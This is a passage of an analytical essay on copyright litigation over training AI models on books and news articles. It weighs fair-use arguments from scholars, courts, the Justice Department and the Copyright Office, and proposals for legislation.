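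In proposing a principle of fair learning, Lemley and Casey were arguing for what the law should be. They found support in *Sega* and the book-search cases, but admitted that the case law does not state the principle explicitly. They warned that courts might reject it because AI companies copy whole works for profit, some of their products compete with the people whose work they copied, and judges dislike free riding. The principle would also unsettle existing law. They thought the scientists in *Texaco* had a plausible claim to fair learning, since they wanted the data in the journal articles and cared little for the prose. But *Texaco*, which rejected the fair use defense, binds Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation, so he cannot adopt the principle in full.

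In his ruling for Anthropic, Judge Alsup found that the company had valued the authors' books for their expression. This exposes a different weakness in the comparison with stop signs, because a company that wants its model to write well has an obvious reason to prefer well-written books. Alsup still found the training fair, which suggests that AI companies can win without claiming that they had no interest in the books' expression. They can say that, whatever they were looking for, the model ends up with general patterns of good writing, which no author owns. The claim that they had no interest in expression works better for news, because so much of what a model can learn from a news report is fact.

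### The exceptions Lemley and Casey made

Lemley and Casey wrote that machines should "generally" be free to train on copyrighted works, and they chose the word deliberately. Their main exception is for systems that learn from creative works to produce more of the same kind. MuseNet, which OpenAI released in 2019, composed music in the style of well-known artists. Lemley and Casey considered a system that learns to write Ariana Grande songs a much harder case, though they thought the learning might still be fair if courts dealt with its songs separately. A program that wrote new songs in Taylor Swift's style, or translated an entire book, seemed to them closer to a substitute than a transformation.

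Chatbots are hard to place under this exception because the same model can explain a tax form and write a detective story. Many of the examples in the 2021 article, such as cars and facial recognition, fell clearly outside the exception, but the products that publishers are now suing over fall partly within it.

Lemley and Casey also excluded copying a competitor's entire training dataset. The company that built it may own rights in how it selected and arranged the contents, and the dataset's value lies in its use for training. More generally, they thought it reasonable for developers to license a comprehensive database when possible. Ross comes fairly close to this exception because it drew on a competitor's editorial system. A newspaper could argue that copying its archive does too, although Lemley and Casey's argument about individual works would still cover each article.

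They added in a footnote that the principle protects copying but may not give anyone a right to access works that the owner has not made freely available, so they expected AI companies to pay for many works. The principle therefore does little to help a company that took books from a shadow library or bypassed a newspaper's paywall.

### Whether a machine learns

Calling training "learning" makes it sound like something the law already allows. The U.S. Department of Justice also compares training to human learning in its statement supporting OpenAI. As a teenager, the writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked, and the department thinks it would be absurd if she had owed him anything each time she published.

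One objection is that the statute regulates copying, and reading a book makes no copy. Lemley and Casey reply, fairly, that people now read on screens, and almost anything a person does with a digital book makes copies too. Judge Chhabria's point about scale is harder to answer, since Didion could not write millions of pages a day. Also, unlike a person's memory, a trained model is a product that an AI company can duplicate, sell access to or let the public download, together with any passages it retains. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026), an article about the two California rulings, likewise discusses the limits of comparing training with human learning.

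Lemley has since warned against relying on such comparisons. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), he and Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, argue that metaphors such as memory, storage and compression cannot settle how copyright applies to a model, because the answer depends on how a particular model handles a particular text. If they are right, calling training "learning" adds little, and a court should decide whether it is fair by looking at what the company copied and what the model can produce.

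### Licensing millions of works

Lemley and Casey also make a practical argument that does not depend on comparing AI with people. They concluded that if owners could demand permission, most of them would still not get paid, because the developer would have to give up the project. A training set may contain works by millions of owners, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them. A developer could buy a licence from whoever compiled the collection, but this would not protect it if the compiler lacked the rights, because a company can infringe copyright without being at fault. Lemley and Casey pointed to Electronic Arts, which abandoned its college football video game after a court held in 2013 that thousands of former players each had a right to stop it.

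They also worried that companies such as Google and Facebook, which already held large collections of data, could carry on while newcomers could not. Smaller datasets with gaps would lead to worse products, such as facial recognition software that misidentifies members of minorities more often.

Large publishers are much easier to find than anonymous photographers, and AI companies have been signing licences with them since 2023. Lemley and Casey had accepted that organisations might one day license individual works for training, but expected that gathering all the necessary rights would take a long time. Their expectation still seems right for the web as a whole, but it is a poor reason not to pay a publisher that already sells such licences. *Texaco* lets courts separate the two situations, because the Second Circuit counted lost fees where publishers already had a working system for collecting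 them.

The Justice Department takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible. It does share the worry that licensing could reduce competition, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. It also argues that requiring licences would slow innovation in any case.

### Lemley's clients and later views

In 2023 Lemley and five Stanford colleagues warned in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* that fair use is not guaranteed. They were most concerned about models whose outputs resemble copyrighted training material and affect its market, and they discussed technical ways for developers to reduce the risk.

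In this period Lemley represented defendants in the suits against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, according to the disclosure in Lemley and Cooper's article. He dropped Meta as a client in January 2025 over what he called Mark Zuckerberg's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness", Bloomberg's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025) reported. He said he still believed Meta was right about copyright, and SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires Meta as a client* (2025) quoted him as hoping it would win. By July 2026 he had no clients. His past work is a reason to read him with some care, but he published the main argument before any of these suits began and has kept to it since he stopped representing the companies.

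In September 2025, Stanford's intellectual property clinic filed a brief for Ross on behalf of six developers of legal research tools, who feared that a ruling against Ross would entrench the few companies that dominate the market (Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein, 2025, *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms*). Five copyright professors filed a separate brief for Ross. Lemley did not take part in the clinic's brief or sign the professors' brief.

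More recently, in a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Lemley said he expects the suits over training to fail under current US law, according to Legal.io's summary, *AI Initiative Speaker Series*. But he sees a risk in the licences that AI companies are buying, because these create a market for training data and may make it harder for later entrants to argue that no such market exists. He also thinks Judge Alsup's treatment of pirated books could be dangerous, because a company that copies the open web cannot check whether every site had the right to post its content. He considers retrieval more likely than training to raise copyright problems, since the system deliberately fetches and uses a specific source, and this should encourage news publishers. He also mentioned licences for high-value sources such as news as one way to keep good information available to AI systems.

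He and Cooper have since examined whether the finished model is itself a copy of the works, an issue that *Fair Learning* largely passed over. No US court has decided this. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to ask how easily someone can get a work out of the model. A court will probably find that the model contains a copy if a short prompt reliably produces a book almost word for word, and probably won't if thousands of attempts produce nothing. Books that emerge only after hundreds or thousands of tries are harder to classify, because the model could just as well have produced countless other texts that nobody has written.

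Some models would fail this test for a few famous books, according to an extraction study that Lemley co-wrote. A company that copied such a model would also be copying those books, even if no user ever asked for the text. It could still argue fair use, but it would have to defend a copy that lasts as long as the model does. In the Stanford talk, Lemley worried that companies that release models for public download would suffer most, because each download could be a separate infringement. He and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law.

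A model that can reproduce a novel has kept the author's expression as well as the parts copyright does not protect. This qualifies the 2021 argument, which assumed that machines generally take only the unprotected parts.

### Non-expressive use

Matthew Sag, who has joined or filed briefs in both *Ross* and the OpenAI litigation, reaches a similar conclusion. He reasons that copyright exists to let authors control how their original expression reaches an audience. If a computer processes a copy and none of that expression reaches anyone as a result, the copying has not taken away the author's audience. Sag calls this non-expressive use and argues that courts have consistently found it fair.

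In *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*, Lee, Sag, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) set out the precedents for the Third Circuit. Besides *Sega*, they cited a case in which a company copied Sony's PlayStation code while developing a product that contained none of it. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a plagiarism-detection service copied students' papers to compare them with new ones, and the appeals court found this use "completely unrelated to expressive content". In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit allowed libraries to make a searchable database of scanned books. A year later, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the same court also found a transformative purpose in a tool that counts how often a word appears in books from different periods.

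The professors' argument applies to a language model only if two more things are true. Training must extract statistical relationships between words, which nobody owns, and the finished model must produce text that is not substantially similar to what it trained on. If both are true, the public gets a new tool but none of the authors' expression.

Lemley and Casey thought the non-expressive account overlapped with theirs but missed the main point. In their view, training is fair because the developer benefits only from the unprotected parts of the work, whether or not anyone sees the copies. The difference matters for a model that learns from novels to write novels. Its developer wants the expression, which is a problem under Lemley and Casey's principle, but may have a good defence under Sag's as long as the new novels copy nothing from the old ones. Sag was once more cautious about this,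 and Lemley and Casey cite a 2019 article in which he called copying to create new works a tougher case for fair use.

The facts in *Ross* were unusually favorable to the theory. No customer ever saw a headnote, so the copying was about as non-expressive as copying can be. The five professors argued that Judge Bibas had confused the copied work with the tool that Ross built from it, and that he was wrong to confine *Sega* to computer code when the later cases involved books and term papers. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross anyway. At least in that circuit, a company cannot win just by keeping the copied text away from the public. The developer of a general language model is better placed in one respect, because Ross could have written its own questions but no developer could write billions of pages of training text itself.

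The theory's precedents also come from a different kind of technology. Writing mainly about Europe, Stober and Dornis (2025) argue in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* that European law's exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections to find patterns, does not cover generative AI because training it differs fundamentally from such analysis. The American cases show a similar difference. Google's search showed people which books contained a phrase, and the plagiarism service checked for teachers whether a student had copied, whereas a chatbot writes text that some people will read instead of a book or an article. Sag can reply that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who copy none of their expression. Whether that reply is good enough depends on the dispute over market dilution.

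### The argument from university research

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is another of the five who supported Ross. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he recommends that courts hearing these suits look at how university researchers came to train AI on copyrighted works and ask whether the universities had a fair purpose. Congress listed research in section 107 as an example of a fair purpose, so a judge would find it awkward to say the universities had none.

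Lee then argues that because universities and companies have both improved AI by scaling it up, they train it for the same reason, which is to research, develop and improve a new technology. Books and articles serve other purposes, so in his view training has a further purpose of the kind that the Supreme Court looked for in *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle*.

BookCorpus illustrates how university research and commercial training are connected. In 2015, researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT assembled this collection of about 11,000 self-published e-books. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it three years later. This history makes it harder to portray training as a scheme companies devised to avoid paying authors. It also shows that a ruling against training in general could threaten academic work.

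But a court can protect universities without protecting OpenAI, since *Warhol* ties fair use to the specific purpose of the copying and factor one covers whether a use is commercial. *Texaco* is the hardest precedent for Lee, because the people copying there were scientists doing research and still lost, largely because they worked for a company that could have paid. Ross had also set out to build a new kind of AI, but the Third Circuit considered what customers would use the product for and found nearly the same purpose as Westlaw's. Lee's argument therefore gives OpenAI a respectable answer on factor one, but publishers can respond by pointing to the ways people use ChatGPT to get the news.

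### The Justice Department's statement

The Justice Department filed its statement with Judge Stein on 1 September 2026, four weeks before the Third Circuit ruled. The department bases its argument on the Supreme Court's instruction to examine each use of a work separately. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), for example, the Court allowed people to record television programmes at home for private use, but said that selling the same recordings might be different. The department treats copying to train a model as one use and the model's outputs as another, and asks Judge Stein to decide only whether the training is fair.

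On factor one, the department contrasts a newspaper article, which informs or entertains a reader, with a training copy, which helps to build a general-purpose tool. It considers the training use at least as transformative as Google's copying of Java code, and argues that OpenAI's profits should matter little because the purpose is so different. The department thinks factor three also favours OpenAI, because training shows none of the copied text to the public. The Third Circuit has since found that factor three favours Thomson Reuters, despite a similar argument from Ross.

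The department similarly argues on factor four that a training copy reveals nothing to readers, so nobody can use it in place of the article. It adds that outputs cannot cause the relevant kind of harm unless they are substantially similar to the original, and rejects market dilution on that ground. It also asks the judge to weigh the public benefits of language models, which help people write stories, songs and news articles.

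The argument is most vulnerable where it separates training from outputs. The department counts outputs in OpenAI's favor, calling training transformative because the finished model can write new text and beneficial because people make good use of that text. But it leaves outputs out when publishers complain that the same text competes with theirs. The Second Circuit, by contrast, considered how little of each book Google's snippets showed when it ruled on the scanning. A judge who follows that decision can accept that training has its own purpose and still consider what the model delivers to its users.

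Much of the statement concerns policy. The department begins with two executive orders on American leadership in AI, and argues that strict copyright rules would threaten national security and help foreign competitors that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. It also objects that licensing fees would subsidise "old mainstream media companies". As an example of the independent writing that AI makes possible, it cites a writer who used a chatbot to challenge the New York Times's reporting on data centres and water. Judge Stein may consider some of this, because *Google v. Oracle* allows courts to weigh public benefits. But the administration's wish for a strong AI industry is not evidence of how Congress meant the four factors to apply.

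The department also limits its support in ways that matter to publishers. It accepts that an output may not be transformative if the model reconstructs and distributes a copyrighted work, though it argues that a few anomalous outputs would not justify a remedy that shuts down training. It recognises that collecting the works may raise separate questions, and it does not defend downloading pirated books. It does not defend retrieval either, and it points out that publishers already sell AI companies access to paywalled and real-time content. Judge Stein could accept everything the department says about training and still rule against OpenAI over how it obtained the books, what ChatGPT reproduces, or how it answers questions about current news.

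## The case that training on books and news is not fair use

The Justice Department wants Judge Stein to assess training separately from what the model later writes. Publishers and the scholars who agree with them reply that AI companies copy articles and books to sell a product, and that under *Warhol* a court has to ask what that product is for. If people use it to get the kind of writing the company copied, they argue, the product's novelty and usefulness do not excuse the copying. This argument is strong against retrieval and against models built to produce one kind of work. It is harder to make against a general-purpose model, as some of the publishers' allies have acknowledged.

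### What the copying is for

In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court assessed the foundation's licence to the magazine, not Warhol's making of the portrait. Fifteen copyright scholars relied on this in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), which supported Thomson Reuters in the *Ross* appeal. They argued that Ross could not win by saying it had copied the headnotes to train an AI system, because the purpose that counted was the legal research its customers did with that system. The Third Circuit took the same approach.

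Under *Warhol*, a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will probably lose factor one unless the copier has some other justification. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the Court accepted that copying may be justified when it is reasonably necessary for a new purpose. A parodist can meet this test because mocking a song requires borrowing enough of it for listeners to recognise, but someone who merely wants to express a new meaning cannot.

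One of the fullest scholarly arguments against the AI companies is *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025) by Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office. Charlesworth points out that the defendants in the precedents the companies cite needed the particular works they copied. Google could not search a book without scanning that book, and Accolade could not learn what Sega's console required without copying Sega's code. A developer of language models does not need any particular novel or newspaper. Charlesworth also quotes Jane Ginsburg, a copyright professor at Columbia, who observes that AI output "generally will not comment, criticize, shed light on" the expression it draws on.

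Charlesworth thinks this leaves the companies with the claim that generative AI is good for society. A court that accepted this claim would have to excuse any beneficial technology that used other people's work for free. Ginsburg had raised a similar objection to broad readings of *Google v. Oracle*. If exact copying "to create new products" were generally transformative, she wrote, it would be hard to think of copying that was not, short of outright piracy of an entire work.

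The publishers' side also argues that *Warhol* weakens the older cases as precedent. Madigan's policy memo for the Hudson Institute, *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, cites the law professor Jiarui Liu's study of fair use decisions before *Warhol*. In that study, courts that found a use transformative went on to find fair use 94 per cent of the time. Madigan thinks the lower courts had misread *Campbell*, and that *Warhol* corrected them by restoring the need for a justification. The Copyright Alliance told Judge Stein in October 2026 that *Warhol* significantly undermines the decisions OpenAI cites, and that even if training were transformative, that would not decide the case. The Second Circuit's ruling against TVEyes supports the second argument.

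AI companies reply that they need a very large body of text, even if they do not need any particular part of it. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that it had "an overwhelming justification" because a model can learn accurately only from more material than anyone could license individually. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Ross, objects to the emphasis on final products. In an essay published on Techdirt, *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training*, it argued that a court should ask whether the model is a new creation with its own purpose, not whether one of its uses might reduce demand for a book. Two years after *Warhol*, Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative.

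Charlesworth's point about necessity is good, but it does not go as far as she suggests. If a developer can do without any given newspaper, it can leave out those that refuse permission and pay those that agree. But it may not be able to do without all publishers at once. Whether enough free and licensable text exists to train a competitive model is a factual question that cannot be settled by citing *Warhol*.

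The bigger difficulty is deciding what a chatbot is for. Ross sold a product with one use, and the fifteen scholars relied on this to explain why *Bartz* and *Kadrey* came out differently. They wrote in a footnote that generative AI can write its own text and "be put to myriad uses". Ard (2025) argues in *Copyright's Latent Space* that a test that compares the purpose of a use with the purpose of the original work is hard to apply to copying during training. When OpenAI copies an article, it cannot know whether the model will use what it learned to summarise the news or to fix a spreadsheet. Under *Warhol*, judges look at each use separately, but the company makes one training copy for all of them, a situation the Court had no reason to consider.

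### Texaco and Google Books

*Texaco* and *Authors Guild v. Google* both bind Judge Stein, so each side has to explain why the other's case is different.

The publishers' side argues that Google won because it showed readers so little of the books. Charlesworth lists the many phrases the Second Circuit used to limit its ruling to the service as Google then ran it. The court said the project "tests the boundaries of fair use", and that Google would most likely have needed a licence if it had given readers much more access to the books' expression. In *HathiTrust*, a search returned only page numbers and a count of how often the term appeared. People who found a book through either service still had to get hold of it to read it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an article may have no reason to open it.

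The copying in *Texaco* looks more like what AI companies do. Texaco's scientists copied whole journal articles for their content. The company sold none of the photocopies, but the Second Circuit still counted the economic advantage it gained by not paying for more copies. The court described a systematic process that served to "multiply available copies while avoiding payment". A publisher can make much the same argument against OpenAI, which copied whole articles on a far larger scale to build a commercial product.

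Publishers' organisations have urged Judge Stein to think about payment in this way. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 outside briefs at the 30 October deadline, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight neutral. The Association of American Publishers filed one of them with CCC (formerly the Copyright Clearance Center), whose photocopying licences helped decide *Texaco*. They argued that excusing unpaid copying defeats the purpose of copyright where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable", and that it moves money from those who paid to produce the works to an industry that took none of the risk. Their argument depends on whether lost training fees count as market harm, which the two sides dispute under factor four.

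OpenAI has a good answer to *Texaco*, at least for pretraining. The scientists' photocopies served the same purpose as the journal because the scientists meant to read them, whereas nobody reads a training copy. Google also copied millions of whole books for profit, and the Second Circuit cared mainly about what the public received. A snippet reproduces a few lines of a book exactly, so a language model that writes only new text shows readers even less of the original than Google did. Publishers can reply that a snippet leads people to the book and a chatbot's answer does not, but that argument is about competition from new writing rather than the copies at issue in *Texaco*.

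*Texaco* fits retrieval much better. When ChatGPT fetches an article to answer a question about it, the user wants the contents for the same reason a subscriber would. Charlesworth wrote in 2025 that AI companies had so far said little to justify this copying. The U.S. Copyright Office also considers retrieval less likely to be transformative than pretraining when the system produces a summary or abridgement of an article instead of a link. It cites a 1999 case in which the Second Circuit found abstracts of Japanese news articles "not in the least 'transformative'" because they were mostly direct translations. A company that uses retrieval can still argue that its answers convey only facts, which copyright does not protect under *Feist*. That argument may protect the answer, but the system still copied the full article to write it.

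### Whether training takes expression

Lemley, Casey and Sag all defend training partly by arguing that the finished model gives the public none of the authors' expression, or that developers mostly want something else. Publishers answer that pretraining tests the model's predictions against the author's exact words. If a reporter wrote that the mayor "stormed out" of a meeting, training scores the model on predicting those words, with no credit for "left angrily", which reports the same fact. The Association of American Publishers therefore told the U.S. Copyright Office that training extracts an author's expressive choices, "the words an author used, and the order in which they were placed".

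The Office largely agreed. Developers train language models on passages that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long. In the Office's view, the models absorb how authors choose and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". It concluded that training is not "non-expressive" when the company uses the model to generate expressive work.

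The book authors suing OpenAI try to show that the company wanted their expression. Their summary judgment motion, which the Authors Guild (2026) describes, quotes public statements by Tarun Gogineni, OpenAI's head of model writing quality. He described a "research mission" of getting GPT models to write the last two books of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the unfinished series by plaintiff George R.R. Martin, and said the models depended on "the vast lineage of human mastery recorded in bytes". The plaintiffs chose these remarks, and one employee's enthusiasm does not prove why OpenAI copied any given book. But the remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer cares about novels only as a source of facts and grammar.

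Charlesworth goes further and claims that the works remain in the model. A table could list every word of *Pride and Prejudice* by position, with "It" first, "is" second and so on. The table would be "information about" the novel, but it would also be the novel, because you could write out the whole book from it. Charlesworth sees the numbers inside a model the same way, and compares training to turning CDs into digital files, which a New York court refused to treat as fair use in *UMG v. MP3.com* (2000). On this view the model is itself a derivative work or a compilation of everything it trained on.

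The table is a misleading comparison for most works. It keeps every word in its place, whereas millions of texts together shape a model's internal values, and training on a book does not guarantee that anyone can extract it. The Office quotes a more careful account by Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who write that the patterns a model learns may be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". It gives the example of the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 per cent and each later word more than 90 per cent, so the pattern it had learned was the sentence itself. But Chomsky's sentence is famous and appears in countless texts, unlike an ordinary news story.

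*Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (Sag, 2024) defends training, even if models learn from expression, as long as they do not communicate that expression to new audiences. Charlesworth objects that no court has adopted such a rule. In *Sega*, which Sag cites, the Ninth Circuit did say that intermediate copying may infringe even if the end product does not. But the court was deciding whether the copying needed a defence at all, and it went on to find fair use. Charlesworth has shown that an end product free of copied text does not guarantee a win, though Sag can still say that such a product has usually helped the defendant.

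### Paying to learn

Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University and one of the fifteen scholars in *Ross*, makes an argument that works even if models store very little. In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), he assumes that a commercial model never produces anything substantially similar to its training works, and he expects verbatim copying by chatbots to become rarer. He then asks whether, on those assumptions, the developer should be free to use any work it likes.

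He answers that human authors also learn from copyrighted works and usually produce nothing that infringes them, yet copyright gives them no general exemption for learning. They pay for most of what they read, directly or indirectly, by buying books, using libraries that bought them or looking at advertisements. The Copyright Office similarly says that a student's educational purpose would not make it fair use to copy every book in a library. The Justice Department's comparison with Joan Didion omits that she needed a copy of Hemingway's stories before she could type them out without owing him anything more.

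Brauneis then examines the claim that machines, unlike people, make only non-expressive use of what they read. He finds three meanings of "expression" in the debate:

- *Constitutive expression* is the set of choices that make up the work, such as its words and their order. Machines use it in training just as human authors do in learning.
- *Actionable expression* is expression that reappears in the new work closely enough to support an infringement claim. Machines rarely use it, but neither do human learners, so a court that excused training for this reason would have to excuse all learning.
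- *Felt expression* is what a reader enjoys or is moved by. Machines feel nothing, so this does separate them from people. Brauneis thinks it should make no legal difference, because copyright protects the value of a work for education as well as for entertainment.

This is a better reply to Sag than Charlesworth's because it accepts the facts that matter most to his argument. A defender of training can answer that human learners pay the price of a book, not the very different price of a licence. If AI companies owed no more than people do, they would only need to buy one copy of each work. Anthropic did this with the print books it scanned, and Alsup approved. Publishers would earn far less from such sales than they hope to get from licensing.

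Brauneis doubts that training is equivalent to reading, so he would not accept that buying a work settles whether a company may train on it. Copyright leaves people free to read what they have bought, and he argues that this freedom is based on human limits that training algorithms exceed. The Copyright Office adopted the point, adding that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that writes at superhuman speed. Brauneis also thinks computers differ from readers because they cannot enjoy a work or act on that enjoyment. That argument is slightly inconsistent with his view that feeling should make no legal difference, and the argument about human limits is more persuasive.

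He has some sympathy for copying that only tests whether a technology works. He reasons that investors will not pay to license millions of works before they see evidence that the technology will produce something valuable. This reasoning would protect much of the university research on which Edward Lee bases his argument for fair use, but not a company that goes on to sell the model.

### The Copyright Office's report

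The Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, took a position between the two sides. It said that training a general model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". As an example, it contrasted copies of Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep* with a model that can translate emails and correct grammar. But it said that how transformative the training is depends on how the company uses the model.

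The Office considers training most transformative when the company uses the model for research or for a closed task that does not replace the originals, such as screening social media posts. It considers training least transformative when the model produces close copies, as when a developer trains an image model on a popular cartoon to generate its characters. The Office placed models trained on one kind of work to make more of that kind for the same audience between these two. It called this use "at best, modestly transformative" and gave the example of a model that learns from music recordings to generate new ones. The same model would have a better claim to being transformative if the company used it to remove unwanted distortion from recordings.

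The Copyright Office would consider training more transformative if the developer later adds effective restrictions that block requests for copyrighted passages or make the model refuse to write expressive works at all. Getting a nonprofit to do the copying, which copyright owners call "data laundering", is not enough alone to improve a company's position. The Office said courts should ask whether the use itself serves a commercial purpose, whatever the organisation's legal status.

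Madigan quotes the Copyright Office's overall conclusion that a company goes beyond fair use, as courts have so far defined it, when it exploits "vast troves of copyrighted works" for profit and its model's writing competes with those works, especially if it got them illegally. He reads the report as confirming that training is not inherently transformative, whereas IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) leads with the report's statement that training is often transformative. Both accounts are accurate. The Office objected to a combination of facts, so a company with lawful copies, good filters and a model that people use mainly for office work could argue that the conclusion does not apply to it.

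The Electronic Frontier Foundation's essay in Techdirt said the Office repeatedly confused training with using a model to produce similar works. It also called the report a rushed draft and accused the Office of overstepping its role by making a policy judgement about the value of AI. The first criticism repeats the disagreement over *Warhol*. The Office had anticipated this criticism by citing cases, including *Google Books* and *HathiTrust*, in which courts considered what the initial copying was for.

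The report's standing has been in doubt since it appeared. The Office released it on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version, one day after the Trump administration fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. The day after the release, the administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who led the Office. In July, HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) described it as unclear how far the report would become Office policy. In late August, Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that a final version was still expected.

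This matters less than it may seem, because even a final report would not bind a court. The authors in *Kadrey* filed the draft with Judge Chhabria and asked him to defer to it, but a judge need follow such a document only as far as its reasoning persuades him. Judge Stein also has the Justice Department's statement, which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about outputs. He can weigh the two on their arguments about fair use, which the dismissals do not affect.

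### Knowingly using pirated copies

In their motion, the book authors accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating books, training on them and trading them with each other "as currency". According to the Authors Guild, the brief says that OpenAI "built the foundations of its business on mass piracy". Bruni notes that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* provide no agreed answer to these accusations.

The plaintiffs' supporters say a company that knows it is using stolen copies should not benefit from a defence based on fairness. The News/Media Alliance told the U.S. Copyright Office that this is "bad faith or unclean hands", and would apply the same label to companies that should have known the copies were stolen. Another argument is about equal treatment. The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* asks what legal argument would stop an ordinary person from downloading almost any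 book if AI companies may do so to train their models.

News publishers have a similar complaint. The Copyright Alliance told the Office that C4, a Google training dataset, contained works from subscription websites as well as pirated books. A newspaper could argue that a company that knowingly got around its paywall is no better than one that used a shadow library.

Defenders answer that fair use depends on the use, not the user's character. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role and repeated an earlier judge's remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds that owners have no right to control fair uses. Copyright professors Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman told the Copyright Office that "context matters" and that it would be unwise to require lawful access in every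 case. They worried that courts could forbid academic research on illegal collections of text without much benefit to copyright owners. But they also acknowledged the argument that owners may charge for access even when they cannot charge for the use, and that a commercial company should need a compelling reason to avoid paying.

The Office concluded that knowingly using a pirated or illegally accessed dataset "should weigh against fair use without being determinative". It thought the Supreme Court's doubts about whether bad faith matters came from a different situation, in which defendants had gone ahead after the owner refused permission, and that piracy went a step further. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Court counted it against the magazine that it had knowingly used a "purloined manuscript" of President Ford's memoirs. But the Ninth Circuit let Google defend its image search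 as fair use although some of the pictures came from infringing websites. Copying such pages when a crawler happens on them is easier to excuse than having an employee deliberately download LibGen.

The Copyright Alliance cites a Second Circuit precedent for Judge Stein to consider, *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004). Critics of a self-improvement course had published parts of its confidential manual, which they got from a participant who had promised to keep it secret. The court was willing to count bad faith against the critics but said it would not automatically defeat fair use, and they won. The decision predates *Google v. Oracle*, so OpenAI can argue that even this limited role for bad faith is now doubtful. If Stein follows *NXIVM*, knowing piracy could tip a close case but would probably not outweigh a strong finding that training is transformative.

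The authors may do better with Alsup's approach to pirated libraries, which would not require Stein to decide how much bad faith should count against the training. OpenAI's knowledge would then mainly affect the damages, which can be much higher for wilful infringement.

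## The case for settling the matter by legislation

Judge Stein can decide whether OpenAI infringed the publishers' copyrights, but he cannot set the fee that every AI company should pay for training, and his ruling will not bind a judge in California. Publishers, some copyright lawyers and several members of Congress have argued since 2023 that Congress should settle the dispute instead. Their argument about price is a good one, but none of the main bills before Congress would set a fee. Even in countries that already have statutes on the subject, courts are still deciding some of the hardest questions.

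### Why some want Congress to decide

In February 2024, two months after the Times sued, IPWatchdog's *Examining the Possibility of Compulsory Copyright Licensing for LLM Training* described fair use as a winner-take-all contest, in which publishers get nothing for training if it is fair use and AI companies may owe billions of dollars in statutory damages if it is not. The article compared waiting for a ruling to a "coin flip" and suggested that a licensing system could pay publishers without exposing AI companies to damages on that scale.

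Judges have a little flexibility. Judge Alsup reached different results for different uses, and a judge who finds infringement can refuse an injunction and let the company keep its model in return for damages. But a judge can award money only after finding infringement, and only to the copyright owners in the case. No judge can make training lawful for every company that pays a set fee, such as a dollar an article.

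Publishers also complain about delay. Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told a Senate subcommittee in January 2024 that many media companies could go out of business before the courts finished, according to *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate* (Tobitt, 2024). MediaPost's *Conde Nast CEO Lynch Urges Congress To Act On GenAI* reported that he wanted Congress to "clarify" that AI companies must license and pay for publishers' content, for both training and output. Almost three years later, Judge Stein has yet to rule on fair use. Thomson Reuters waited more than six years for an appeals court decision about a much simpler product.

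According to InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies*, Lynch also told the senators that generative AI is not fair use. If the law were that clear, publishers would not need Congress to clarify it, so their request makes more sense as protection against losing in court.

Someone can support legislation without believing that training infringes copyright. Mark Lemley expects the suits over training to fail, but he and Feder Cooper suggest changing the law, mostly to protect developers whose models have memorised books. A likely defeat in court also gives publishers a reason to lobby. IPWatchdog predicted that a win for the AI companies would increase support for a statute, since publishers would then have no other way to get paid for training.

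### What a statute could do

The simplest design would require an AI company to get the owner's consent before training on a work and to pay whatever the two agreed. Lynch favoured this design and said the legislative fix "can be simple", with the rest left to the market, according to Complete Music Update's *US Congress told to clarify AI training is not fair use* (2024). Its main weakness is the number of owners, which is why Lemley and Casey expected most of them to go unpaid. A newspaper group can negotiate with OpenAI, but a company is more likely to leave out an obscure blog than to track down its author. The U.S. Copyright Office has pointed out that developers have trained some AI systems entirely on licensed or public domain works. A consent rule would therefore not make AI development impossible, though such systems do not prove that a developer could build a leading chatbot this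 way.

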